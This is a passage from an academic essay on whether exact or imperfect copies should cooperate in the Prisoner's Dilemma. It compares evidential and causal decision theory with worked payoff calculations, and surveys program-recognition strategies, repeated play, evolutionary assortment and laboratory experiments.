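If Bryan is Andrea's copy, however, he will notice the same thing at the same moment. If she switches to defecting in the hope of a shorter sentence, he will switch too, and she won't get one. Hofstadter made this point about his own players, who cannot undercut one another because any reason one of them finds for defecting, the others will find too.

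In Peterson's game, a copy who confesses expects ten years in prison and believes he would have got twenty by denying. A copy who denies expects two years, and a causal decision theorist will say he would have got one by confessing. A careful defender of confession accepts that the copy who denies is better off. On the causal view, though, he is better off because his partner denied, and he wasted his chance to gain from that by confessing.

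### The calculation with Peterson's prison terms

Evidential decision theory makes the symmetry argument precise and extends it to imperfect copies. Let *p* be the probability that Col's choice matches Row's, whichever choice Row makes. As before, T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. The expected payoffs are:

- Denying: *p*R + (1 − *p*)S
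- Confessing: *p*P + (1 − *p*)T

Denying is better when *p*(R − P) is greater than (1 − *p*)(T − S). Rearranged, the condition is:

*p* > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

T − S is the gap between a player's payoffs in the two outcomes where the players choose differently, and R − P is the gap in the two where they choose the same. The larger T − S is relative to R − P, the more reliable the copy has to be.

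In Peterson's story the gaps are 19 and 8 years, so the threshold is 19/27, or about 0.70. In Lewis's version, where M is the million and *r*M is the thousand, T is M + *r*M, R is M, P is *r*M and S is 0. The gaps are (1 + *r*)M and (1 − *r*)M, so the threshold is (1 + *r*)/2, as Lewis found. Collins does the same calculation for prisoners who get one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other gets ten years. The threshold is then 10/14, or about 0.71, though Collins thinks the calculation has no bearing on what Andrea should do.

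For Peterson's prisoners, the expected sentences in years are:

| Probability of a match | Row denies | Row confesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 19/27 | 7.33 | 7.33 |
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 |

The formula assumes that Col is equally likely to match either choice. If he is not, the average of the two probabilities still determines Row's better choice in Lewis's game, but not always in Peterson's. As before, *a* is the probability of a match if Row denies and *b* the probability of a match if Row confesses. In Peterson's game, denying is better when 18*a* + 9*b* is more than 19, so *a* counts twice as much as *b*. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.85, their average is above the threshold, but Row expects 9.2 years from denying and only 8.65 from confessing.

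A causal decision theorist uses one probability, *q*, that Col denies, and keeps it the same for both of Row's choices. Row then expects 20 − 18*q* years if he denies and 10 − 9*q* if he confesses:

| Probability that Col denies | Row denies | Row confesses | Years saved by confessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With Peterson's numbers, confessing shortens the expected sentence by one to ten years and always halves it. A copy's estimate of *q* may rise as he leans towards denying and fall as he leans towards confessing, but according to the causal theory he should confess whatever the value of *q*.

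One of Hofstadter's friends, Scott Buresh, combined the two ways of thinking. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and estimated that six or seven of the twenty would cooperate. He then worked out what he would earn against such a group, and defected. Hofstadter objected that such a calculation favours defection whatever the estimate. It does, as the dominance argument implies. Buresh used his own inclinations as evidence about the others but did not treat his final choice as further evidence. Evidential decision theorists think he should have, while causal decision theorists think he was right not to.

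Copies could also randomize. If each denies with probability *d*, using a private coin or die, each expects a sentence of 10 + *d* − 9*d*² years. This is shortest, at two years, when both are certain to deny. Hofstadter also found that certain cooperation was best for his payoffs, where two players who both cooperate with probability *p* expect 1 + 3*p* − *p*² dollars each. In Peterson's game, though, copies who deny with a probability above zero but below one-ninth expect slightly more than the ten years they would serve if both confessed, because when only one denies, that one serves twenty.

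### Bonanno: rational given what the player believes

In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, his essay for Peterson's volume, Bonanno approaches the dispute by defining a rational choice as the best one given what the person wants and believes. This standard is lenient. In 2011 some followers of the radio preacher Harold Camping quit their jobs and sold their homes because he had predicted that God would take the elect up to heaven on 21 May. They acted rationally by Bonanno's definition, and anyone who disagrees has to criticize their beliefs.

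Bonanno then imagines a player who believes that the other player will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. In his table, mutual cooperation gives her a payoff of 2 and mutual defection a payoff of 1, so she cooperates. Her choice is rational given her beliefs, so a critic has to explain what is wrong with those beliefs.

The usual answer to arguments for cooperation between copies is that they violate an independence condition, which says that when a player considers a choice other than the one she has made, she must not change her beliefs about what the other player is doing. Bonanno finds this condition implicit in the standard definition of rational choice in games, which comes from the economist Robert Aumann. That definition compares a player's options while holding her beliefs about the other player fixed, so it assumes the point in dispute. Bonanno credits Oliver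 Board with proving in 2006 that another definition, which lets those beliefs vary with the option she considers, agrees with Aumann's exactly when the player believes that the choices are independent.

The belief doesn't have to be true, either. Suppose someone has swapped the labels on the hot and cold taps, and Ann, who wants hot water, turns the one marked "hot". She gets cold water, but she hasn't been irrational. Similarly, a player can rationally cooperate because she believes the other player would defect if she did, even if he would actually cooperate either way.

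Bonanno gives two reasons to think that the independence condition doesn't bind every rational player. Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green suggested that two choices might be correlated without either causing the other, like measurements on a pair of entangled particles. Wolfgang Spohn proposed that players may see their choices as effects of a common cause. Game theorists already accept such beliefs about other people. In an example of Aumann's, a third player knows that the first two went to the same business school but doesn't know what it teaches. He can reasonably expect them to act alike without thinking that either influences the other. Bonanno concludes that his cooperator's beliefs might be farfetched but "are not necessarily irrational".

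This conclusion is more modest than the symmetry argument's. It permits a player with certain beliefs to cooperate, but it also permits a copy to defect if he believes that his own choice would not affect the other's move. The business-school example also supports less than Bonanno needs. The third player can learn about the second from what the first does, and still deny that the second would have acted differently if the first had. A causal decision theorist likewise accepts that Row's and Col's choices are correlated, but denies that Col would have acted differently if Row had.

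Bonanno's remarks on deliberation offer a better defence. He cites several philosophers who hold that someone still deciding cannot know what she will choose. She has no settled choice to imagine changing, so she asks what will happen if she cooperates, rather than what would have happened if she had. When the other player is her copy, "if I cooperate, so will my copy" is plainly true. The causal theorist has to accept this and still deny that she should base her choice on it.

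### Leslie: ensuring without causing

The philosopher John Leslie thinks a copy has something almost as good as control over the other copy. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, he imagines crossing a plain and coming to what looks like a huge mirror. When he puts out his hand, he feels flesh. The universe is symmetric and deterministic, and he is touching his double, who does whatever he does with left and right reversed. If Leslie throws a stone at a bird, his double throws one at another bird.

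Leslie admits that he does not cause the second throw, because his double's own arm does the throwing, but he says that he can *ensure* it. This is more than having evidence that the double will throw, because in that universe the double has to throw. Leslie calls the relation *quasi-causation* and holds that it is as good as causation for getting things done. For example, someone who wants a chicken's neck wrung in the other half of the universe only has to wring one in this half.

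Leslie then sits opposite a computer replica of himself, with two buttons marked CONFESS and DON'T. The rewards are the same as Lewis's, but in minutes of freedom instead of dollars. Leslie bites his tongue, waves his arms and makes a feint towards CONFESS, and the replica copies everything. He thinks it would be foolish, after this, to press CONFESS on the tiny chance that the copying will fail.

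To show what has gone wrong with the dominance argument, Leslie replaces the replica with an actor who watches him and tries to imitate him. The table of outcomes is unchanged, and CONFESS still earns a thousand minutes more in every column. But nobody should rely on the table when pressing a button will probably cause the actor to press the matching one. Causal decision theory also favors denying in this case. With Peterson's prison terms and an actor who succeeds 92% of the time, the expected sentence is 3.44 years for denying and 9.28 years for confessing. Leslie argues that if the replica is just as sure to match him, it cannot matter that the connection is not causal.

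A causal decision theorist would reply that this difference is the one that matters. If someone forced Row's hand onto the other button, the actor would copy the new move, while the replica would still make the old one. Quasi-causation is also an odd kind of control because, as Leslie himself says, it runs both ways. If Row ensures Col's choice, Col ensures Row's to the same degree.

Leslie can answer the hand-grabbing test in the symmetric universe, because anyone who grabbed Row's hand there would have a double who grabbed Col's. A world in which only Row or only Col confesses would break the laws of that universe, and it is not obvious why Row should care what would happen in such a world. This answer does not work for a computer replica, because an engineer could interfere with Row and leave the replica alone.

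Leslie's argument is weaker still when he extends it to poor replicas. He says that he could have good reason to press DON'T even if the actor made mistakes 49% of the time, and he treats imperfect quasi-causation in the same way. When the stakes are a million minutes against a thousand, this agrees with Lewis's threshold of 0.5005. But a prisoner whose partner matches him 51% of the time does not *ensure* his partner's choice, so Leslie is relying on the ordinary evidential argument, and the idea of a guarantee adds nothing to it.

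### Programs that recognize copies

Row and Col cannot observe each other before they choose. But some computer programs that read each other's code can cooperate for reasons that a causal decision theorist accepts.

In 1988 J. V. Howard described a program that compares the other program's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects if they are not. Suppose two programmers, each concerned only with their own program's sentence, may submit this recognizer, a program that always confesses or one that always denies. With Peterson's prison terms, the results are:

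| | Recognizer | Always confesses | Always denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recognizer** | −2, −2 | −10, −10 | −1, −20 |
| **Always confesses** | −10, −10 | −10, −10 | −1, −20 |
| **Always denies** | −20, −1 | −20, −1 | −2, −2 |

If both submit the recognizer, neither programmer can gain by changing only their own program, so mutual denial results from a Nash equilibrium. The recognizer never does worse than the program that always confesses, and it does better when it meets its own copy. A programmer can choose it without appealing to symmetry, because submitting a different program would cause the other program to confess.

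Comparing code is fragile, since a single extra space in one program would make the two different and lead both to confess. Peter Danielson's *reciprocal cooperator* instead bases its choice on how the other player would respond. It cooperates only if the other would cooperate in return for cooperation and defect in return for defection, so it defects against someone who would cooperate unconditionally. Two reciprocal cooperators could go on forever, each trying to work out the other's response first, so comparing code is simpler when two copies meet.

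Binmore does not object to recognition of this kind. In the review where he dismisses the symmetry argument, he also remarks that a mutant only needs to be able to recognize a copy of itself for cooperation to evolve. Bonanno describes an even simpler case, a computer that receives the player's move as input and repeats it. A player who knew this would cooperate under any decision theory, because her move would cause the computer's.

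None of this helps two prisoners in separate cells. Row may be certain that Col is his copy, but Col's choice does not depend on any inspection of Row. A programmer who had to write one program to run in both cells, and who wanted short prison sentences, would make it deny, because the programmer's one decision would cause both moves. A program that had to decide for itself once it was running in its cell would be in Row's position, and evidential and causal decision theorists would disagree about what it should do.

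## Repeated play, evolution and experiments

Two prisoners who meet only once cannot reward or punish each other. If they will meet again, each can respond to what the other did last time, so one prisoner's choice can cause the other to cooperate or defect in the next round. Even a causal decision theorist may then have a reason to cooperate, whether or not the players are alike.

### When the players know the last round

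Suppose Row and Col will play Peterson's game exactly one hundred times, learning each other's move after every round. No round follows round 100, so the dominance argument applies and both confess. In round 99, they know that both will confess in round 100 whatever they do now, so denying can earn no later reward and they confess again. The same reasoning, which game theorists call *backward induction*, applies to round 98 and every earlier round. Each prisoner is sentenced to a total of 1,000 years, compared with 200 if both had always denied.

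Unlike the one-shot argument, backward induction relies on the players' shared knowledge that both are rational. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Row must also keep believing that Col is rational after Col has denied fifty times in a row, even though the argument implies that a rational Col would never have denied. In 1982 David Kreps and colleagues showed that the game has equilibria in which both players cooperate until shortly before the end if a player thinks there is a small chance that the other is using *Tit for Tat*. This strategy cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last move.

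A known number of rounds doesn't settle the dispute about exact copies, because the induction starts with the last round, where the same dispute arises as in a single game. If copies should confess in a single game, they should confess in round 100, and by induction in every earlier round. An evidential decision theorist who thinks they should deny in a single game will think they should deny in round 100 too, and will therefore reject the argument for confessing in round 99, which assumes that they confess in round 100.

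Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran the first experiment in early 1950, when they had two colleagues play a hundred rounds. Mutual cooperation paid the first player half a cent and the second a cent, while mutual defection paid them nothing and half a cent respectively. If only one defected, he got one cent if he was the first player or two if he was the second, and the other lost a cent. Both players cooperated in 60 of the 100 rounds. They had not played the equilibrium John Nash had defined, and Nash replied that a game of a hundred rounds is not the same as a hundred one-shot games, and that people cannot reason backwards through so many moves. He was right that the experiment did not test one-shot play. Also, unlike copies, the two players faced different problems, because their payoffs were unequal.

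Later experiments fit backward induction better near the end of a game than at the start. Holt, Johnson and Schmidtz (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, their essay for Peterson's volume, report substantial cooperation in repeated games, which tends to collapse in the final period if the players know it is the last. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, pooled earlier experiments and added one of their own. Backward induction predicts defection from the first round whatever the payoffs and length of the game, but both affected how much people cooperated at first. With experience, players who had been cooperating began to defect in earlier and earlier rounds, which moved their play toward the prediction.

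Cooperation also depends on how quickly players can respond. When experimenters divided a sixty-second game into two stages, mutual cooperation was close to zero, but with sixty stages it was almost as common as in a game where players could switch at any moment. A lone defector gains only until the other player reacts, which takes about a second with sixty stages. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues found that in nearly continuous time people cooperated more easily when they knew when the game would end than when it ended at random, the opposite of the usual pattern in discrete rounds.

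### When there may always be another round

Backward induction cannot start if no round is known to be the last. Let *w* be how much the next round counts compared with the present one. It can stand for the probability that there will be a next round, for impatience, or for both. Suppose each prisoner denies until the other confesses and then confesses for ever. If Col follows this plan, Row's total payoffs are:

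- Always denying: −2 / (1 − *w*)
- Confessing from now on: −1 − 10*w* / (1 − *w*)

Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) gives −2 for denying and −1 − 9*w* for confessing, so denying is at least as good when *w* is 1/9 or more. By confessing, Row would save one year now but serve eight extra years in every later round, so even a fairly unlikely future deters it. In general the threshold is (T − R) / (T − P), which varies a good deal between games. In Barrett's *The Prisoner's Dilemma and the coevolution of descriptive and predictive dispositions* (2015), two cooperators serve one year each and two defectors serve two, while a lone defector goes free and the lone cooperator serves three. Cooperating is then at least as good only if the next round counts at least half as much as the present one.

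Repetition permits cooperation but does not guarantee it. Two prisoners who always confess are still in equilibrium, and the folk theorem implies that equilibria exist with any frequency of mutual cooperation, from never to always. Copies who follow the same plan could therefore be following one that leads to little or no cooperation.

Tit for Tat became famous through the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod held around 1980, in which each program played every other program and a clone of itself. It won the first tournament, and then a second with 63 entries whose designers all knew the results of the first. With Peterson's numbers it too sustains cooperation when *w* is at least 1/9, but a player who carries out its threat ends up worse off. If Col confesses once by mistake and both then follow Tit for Tat, they take turns confessing. By retaliating instead of forgiving, Row serves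 one year less in the next round but eighteen more in the round after. Retaliation is therefore worthwhile only when *w* is below 1/18, which is too low for Tit for Tat to sustain cooperation. Permanent confession does not have this weakness, because neither player can gain by being the only one to stop.

Mistakes are even more damaging in a long game. If two Tit for Tat players each make mistakes, however rarely, their long-run average is the mean of the four payoffs, which in Peterson's game is 8.25 years in prison a round instead of two. More forgiving versions do better. According to a formula by Per Molander, the prisoners could forgive up to eight of every nine confessions before a partner would gain by exploiting them. Tit for Tat finished only fourteenth of fifty in a later tournament modelled closely on Axelrod's.

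Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko isolated the effect of repetition in *Facing the Grim Truth* by having people play against robots. The players knew that the robots would retaliate forever if they defected, and the experimenters varied the probability that the game would continue. The players did not have to guess how their opponent would play and had no reason to care about its welfare. The results suggest that carrying out a good strategy takes cognitive skill. They do not apply to cooperation between copies, because the robots respond to the player's past moves.

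### Axelrod's account of the trench truces

Axelrod also used the repeated game to explain the informal truces between enemy soldiers on the Western Front in the First World War. His evidence came from a history by Ashworth, who drew on letters, archives and interviews with veterans. When one side broke a truce, the other retaliated in a limited way. Soldiers showed the harm they could do by shooting accurately at harmless targets such as a barn, and experienced soldiers taught newcomers the local rules. The truces collapsed when senior commanders began to order frequent raids. Headquarters expected prisoners or casualties, so a battalion could not fake a raid and could no longer hold back in return for the enemy's restraint.

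Northcott and Alexandrova argue that this does not explain the truces. Two sides that both played Tit for Tat would never breach a truce, but breaches were common, and retaliation was usually about three times as strong as the offence. Ashworth estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time, and the game does not explain why they arose in some places and not in others. Ashworth's own explanation relies on the different incentives of elite and ordinary units. The soldiers also came to feel morally bound by their truces. Axelrod conceded that this helped the truces last, and that a theorist might best represent it as a change in the payoffs, which could make it a different game.

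According to Northcott and Alexandrova, the game did not even help historians notice the role of reciprocity, because the soldiers had fully understood reciprocity themselves. Some infantrymen had their gunners shell the enemy infantry so that the enemy infantry would press their own gunners to stop firing.

This is a persuasive criticism of Axelrod's explanation. The effect of the raids is still good evidence that the truces depended on each side's ability to respond to the other, but Ashworth had already established that without using the Prisoner's Dilemma. The criticism does not affect the mathematics of repeated play. It also has no bearing on cooperation between copies, because Axelrod's account does not require the two sides to think alike.

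### Peterson's subagents

Peterson's own essay, *The Inner Struggle*, is meant to show why you should cooperate with people you will never meet again. It treats a one-shot game as a repeated game among a person's *subagents*, the parts of a person whose aims can conflict. Row may never see Col again, but Row's subagents will meet again at Row's next decision. If the game between them has no known end, they can keep each other cooperating, as two people who meet repeatedly can.

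Kavka (1993) had already defended the idea of a Prisoner's Dilemma inside one person in *Internal Prisoner's Dilemma Vindicated*. Whether the idea serves Peterson's purpose depends on what the subagents are, because a threat about later rounds deters only a subagent who will still exist then. If the subagents are *time slices*, such as Row today and Row tomorrow, the threat fails because tomorrow's Row cannot punish today's Row, who no longer exists. Today's Row might cooperate out of concern for tomorrow's Row, but not because of the threat. *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* describes dilemmas between time slices in which a person never achieves some long-term good because the contribution at each moment seems too small to matter. The forum post *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* gives an example in which a person's successive selves keep up a self-punishing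 pattern because none can gain by departing from it.

Traits are better candidates because they persist from one decision to the next, so they could punish and reward each other. Roberts (2003), for example, gives each prisoner a "mercenary" and an "altruistic" characteristic and treats all four characteristics as players. In every Nash equilibrium of his game, each prisoner's two characteristics are in conflict.

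Cooperation among Row's subagents does not by itself lead Row to cooperate with Col. Suppose Row's two subagents keep a lasting bargain under which Row denies the charges. If keeping the bargain is worth more to Row than a year of freedom, the prison terms leave out something Row cares about, and on Hausman's view the two prisoners were not playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it isn't, confessing still dominates. The argument works no better if Col is Row's copy, because Col's subagents, though the same as Row's, still meet them only once.

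### Assortment and signals

Evolutionary models can produce cooperation without any reasoning by the players. Each individual belongs to a fixed type, and a type becomes more common when its average payoff exceeds the population average. If individuals meet at random, defectors always do better, for the same reason that confessing dominates denying. Cooperators can do better if individuals meet their own type more often than they would by chance.

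Let *s* be the share of meetings that are with one's own type, with the rest random, and let *x* be the share of cooperators in the population. With Peterson's numbers, the average payoffs are:

- Cooperators: −2*s* + (1 − *s*)(−2*x* − 20(1 − *x*))
- Defectors: −10*s* + (1 − *s*)(−*x* − 10(1 − *x*))

When cooperators are very rare, *x* is close to zero. A cooperator then gets −20 + 18*s* and a defector gets −10, so cooperators spread if *s* is greater than 10/18, or 5/9. When nearly everyone cooperates, *x* is close to one. A cooperator then gets −2 and a defector gets −1 − 9*s*, so cooperators resist defectors if *s* is greater than 1/9. Between these two values of *s*, the outcome depends on where the population starts. If *s* is one-third, for example, cooperation spreads only if more than two-thirds of the population already cooperate.

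In W. D. Hamilton's 1964 theory of kin selection, kinship is one source of assortment, since relatives tend to share inherited dispositions. If *s* equals genetic relatedness, it is one-half for full siblings and one for identical twins. One-half is just too low for rare cooperators to spread in Peterson's game, but easily high enough to protect established ones.

This calculation is closely related to the evidential one. When half the population cooperates, the two types do equally well if *s* is 11/27. The chance of meeting one's own type is then 11/27 plus half of the remaining 16/27, which comes to 19/27, the same threshold as for an imperfect copy. The figures agree because each type's success under selection depends on the partners it actually meets, and an evidential decision theorist likewise weighs each act by the partner's probable move given that act. But the model compares types,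 not the options open to an individual. Any single cooperator would still save time in prison by confessing, so a causal decision theorist can accept the model and still recommend defection.

Signals can help cooperators without changing who meets whom. Barrett notes that real people are often neither ideally rational nor well informed, and examines how dispositions to describe and to predict could evolve together. In models of this kind, a signal sent before play has no meaning at first. Senders vary their signals with what they are about to do, receivers act on the signals, and successful habits spread until the signal describes the sender's move and the receiver can use it to predict that move.

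Suppose a few individuals in a population of defectors send a new signal, deny the charges when their partner also sends it, and otherwise confess. They serve two years when they meet each other and ten when they meet anyone else, while the rest always serve ten. They therefore spread even if all meetings are random. But a mimic who sends the signal and then confesses serves one year and leaves the honest signaller with twenty, so mimics will then spread unless the signal is hard to fake. Howard's recognizer does not have this problem. However, both signals and code that other programs can read help only where one player can influence the other.

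### Experiments on leaving, talking and thinking alike

Many people cooperate in one-shot laboratory games, at least at first. Northcott and Alexandrova cite Binmore and Shaked's conclusion that the great majority defect once they have had time to learn. The early cooperation still needs explaining, and most of the explanations don't involve copies.

Holt and colleagues also consider an option to leave, which changes the game itself. Suppose either prisoner can opt out, which gives both five years. Against a partner who confesses, leaving is better than confessing, so confessing is no longer dominant and mutual confession is no longer an equilibrium. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, separated two ways voluntary participation might help. Cooperators might seek each other out, or the threat of leaving might discipline free-riders. In their one-shot experiment, the threat of leaving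 raised contributions, while whether cooperators could seek each other out seemed to matter little.

Talking before play also helps people cooperate. In *I cannot cheat on you after we talk*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso argue that relevant communication draws people's attention to a social norm, such as keeping promises. If both prisoners feel that breaking a promise to someone who keeps theirs is worse than an extra year in prison, the game becomes a Stag Hunt. The effect of talking is evidence about norms, and it could occur between two people who reason quite differently.

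Acevedo and Krueger's *Evidential Reasoning in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2005) is closer to the question of copies. Northcott and Alexandrova list it among studies of whether people cooperate more when they expect their opponents to cooperate. Such a link would not by itself show evidential reasoning because, as in Sobel's counterexamples, a player can be confident about the other's move without treating their own choice as evidence of it. A fair-minded player might cooperate simply because they expect the other player to.

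Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through Uncertainty*, came closer to separating these explanations by putting Binmore's two questions to real players. The cooperation rate was 3% when players knew that the other had defected, 16% when they knew that the other had cooperated, and 37% when they did not know. Fairness alone cannot easily account for this, since people were less willing to cooperate with a known cooperator than with someone who might be a defector. If everyone who cooperated without knowing had also been willing to cooperate in at least one of the other two cases, at most 19% would have cooperated without knowing.

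One would expect this pattern if some people treat their own choice as evidence about the other player's until they learn what that player did. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) similarly suggests that laboratory cooperation comes partly from players who assume that others reason as they do. Shafir and Tversky thought people acted as if they could influence the other player, without really believing they could. The players may also have failed to think through each possibility in turn. The result is evidence about how people reason, but it doesn't settle whether they reason well.

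Identical twins are the nearest thing to human copies. Segal and Hershberger reported in 1999 that identical twins cooperated more in a Prisoner's Dilemma than fraternal twins did. Kin selection theory predicts this difference, but greater affection and the expectation of lifelong contact could also explain it. Twins who expect to think alike might also cooperate for evidential reasons, but comparing the two kinds of twins cannot show that they do. An experiment to test this would have to vary how likely a partner is to make the same choice while keeping affection and future contact the same.
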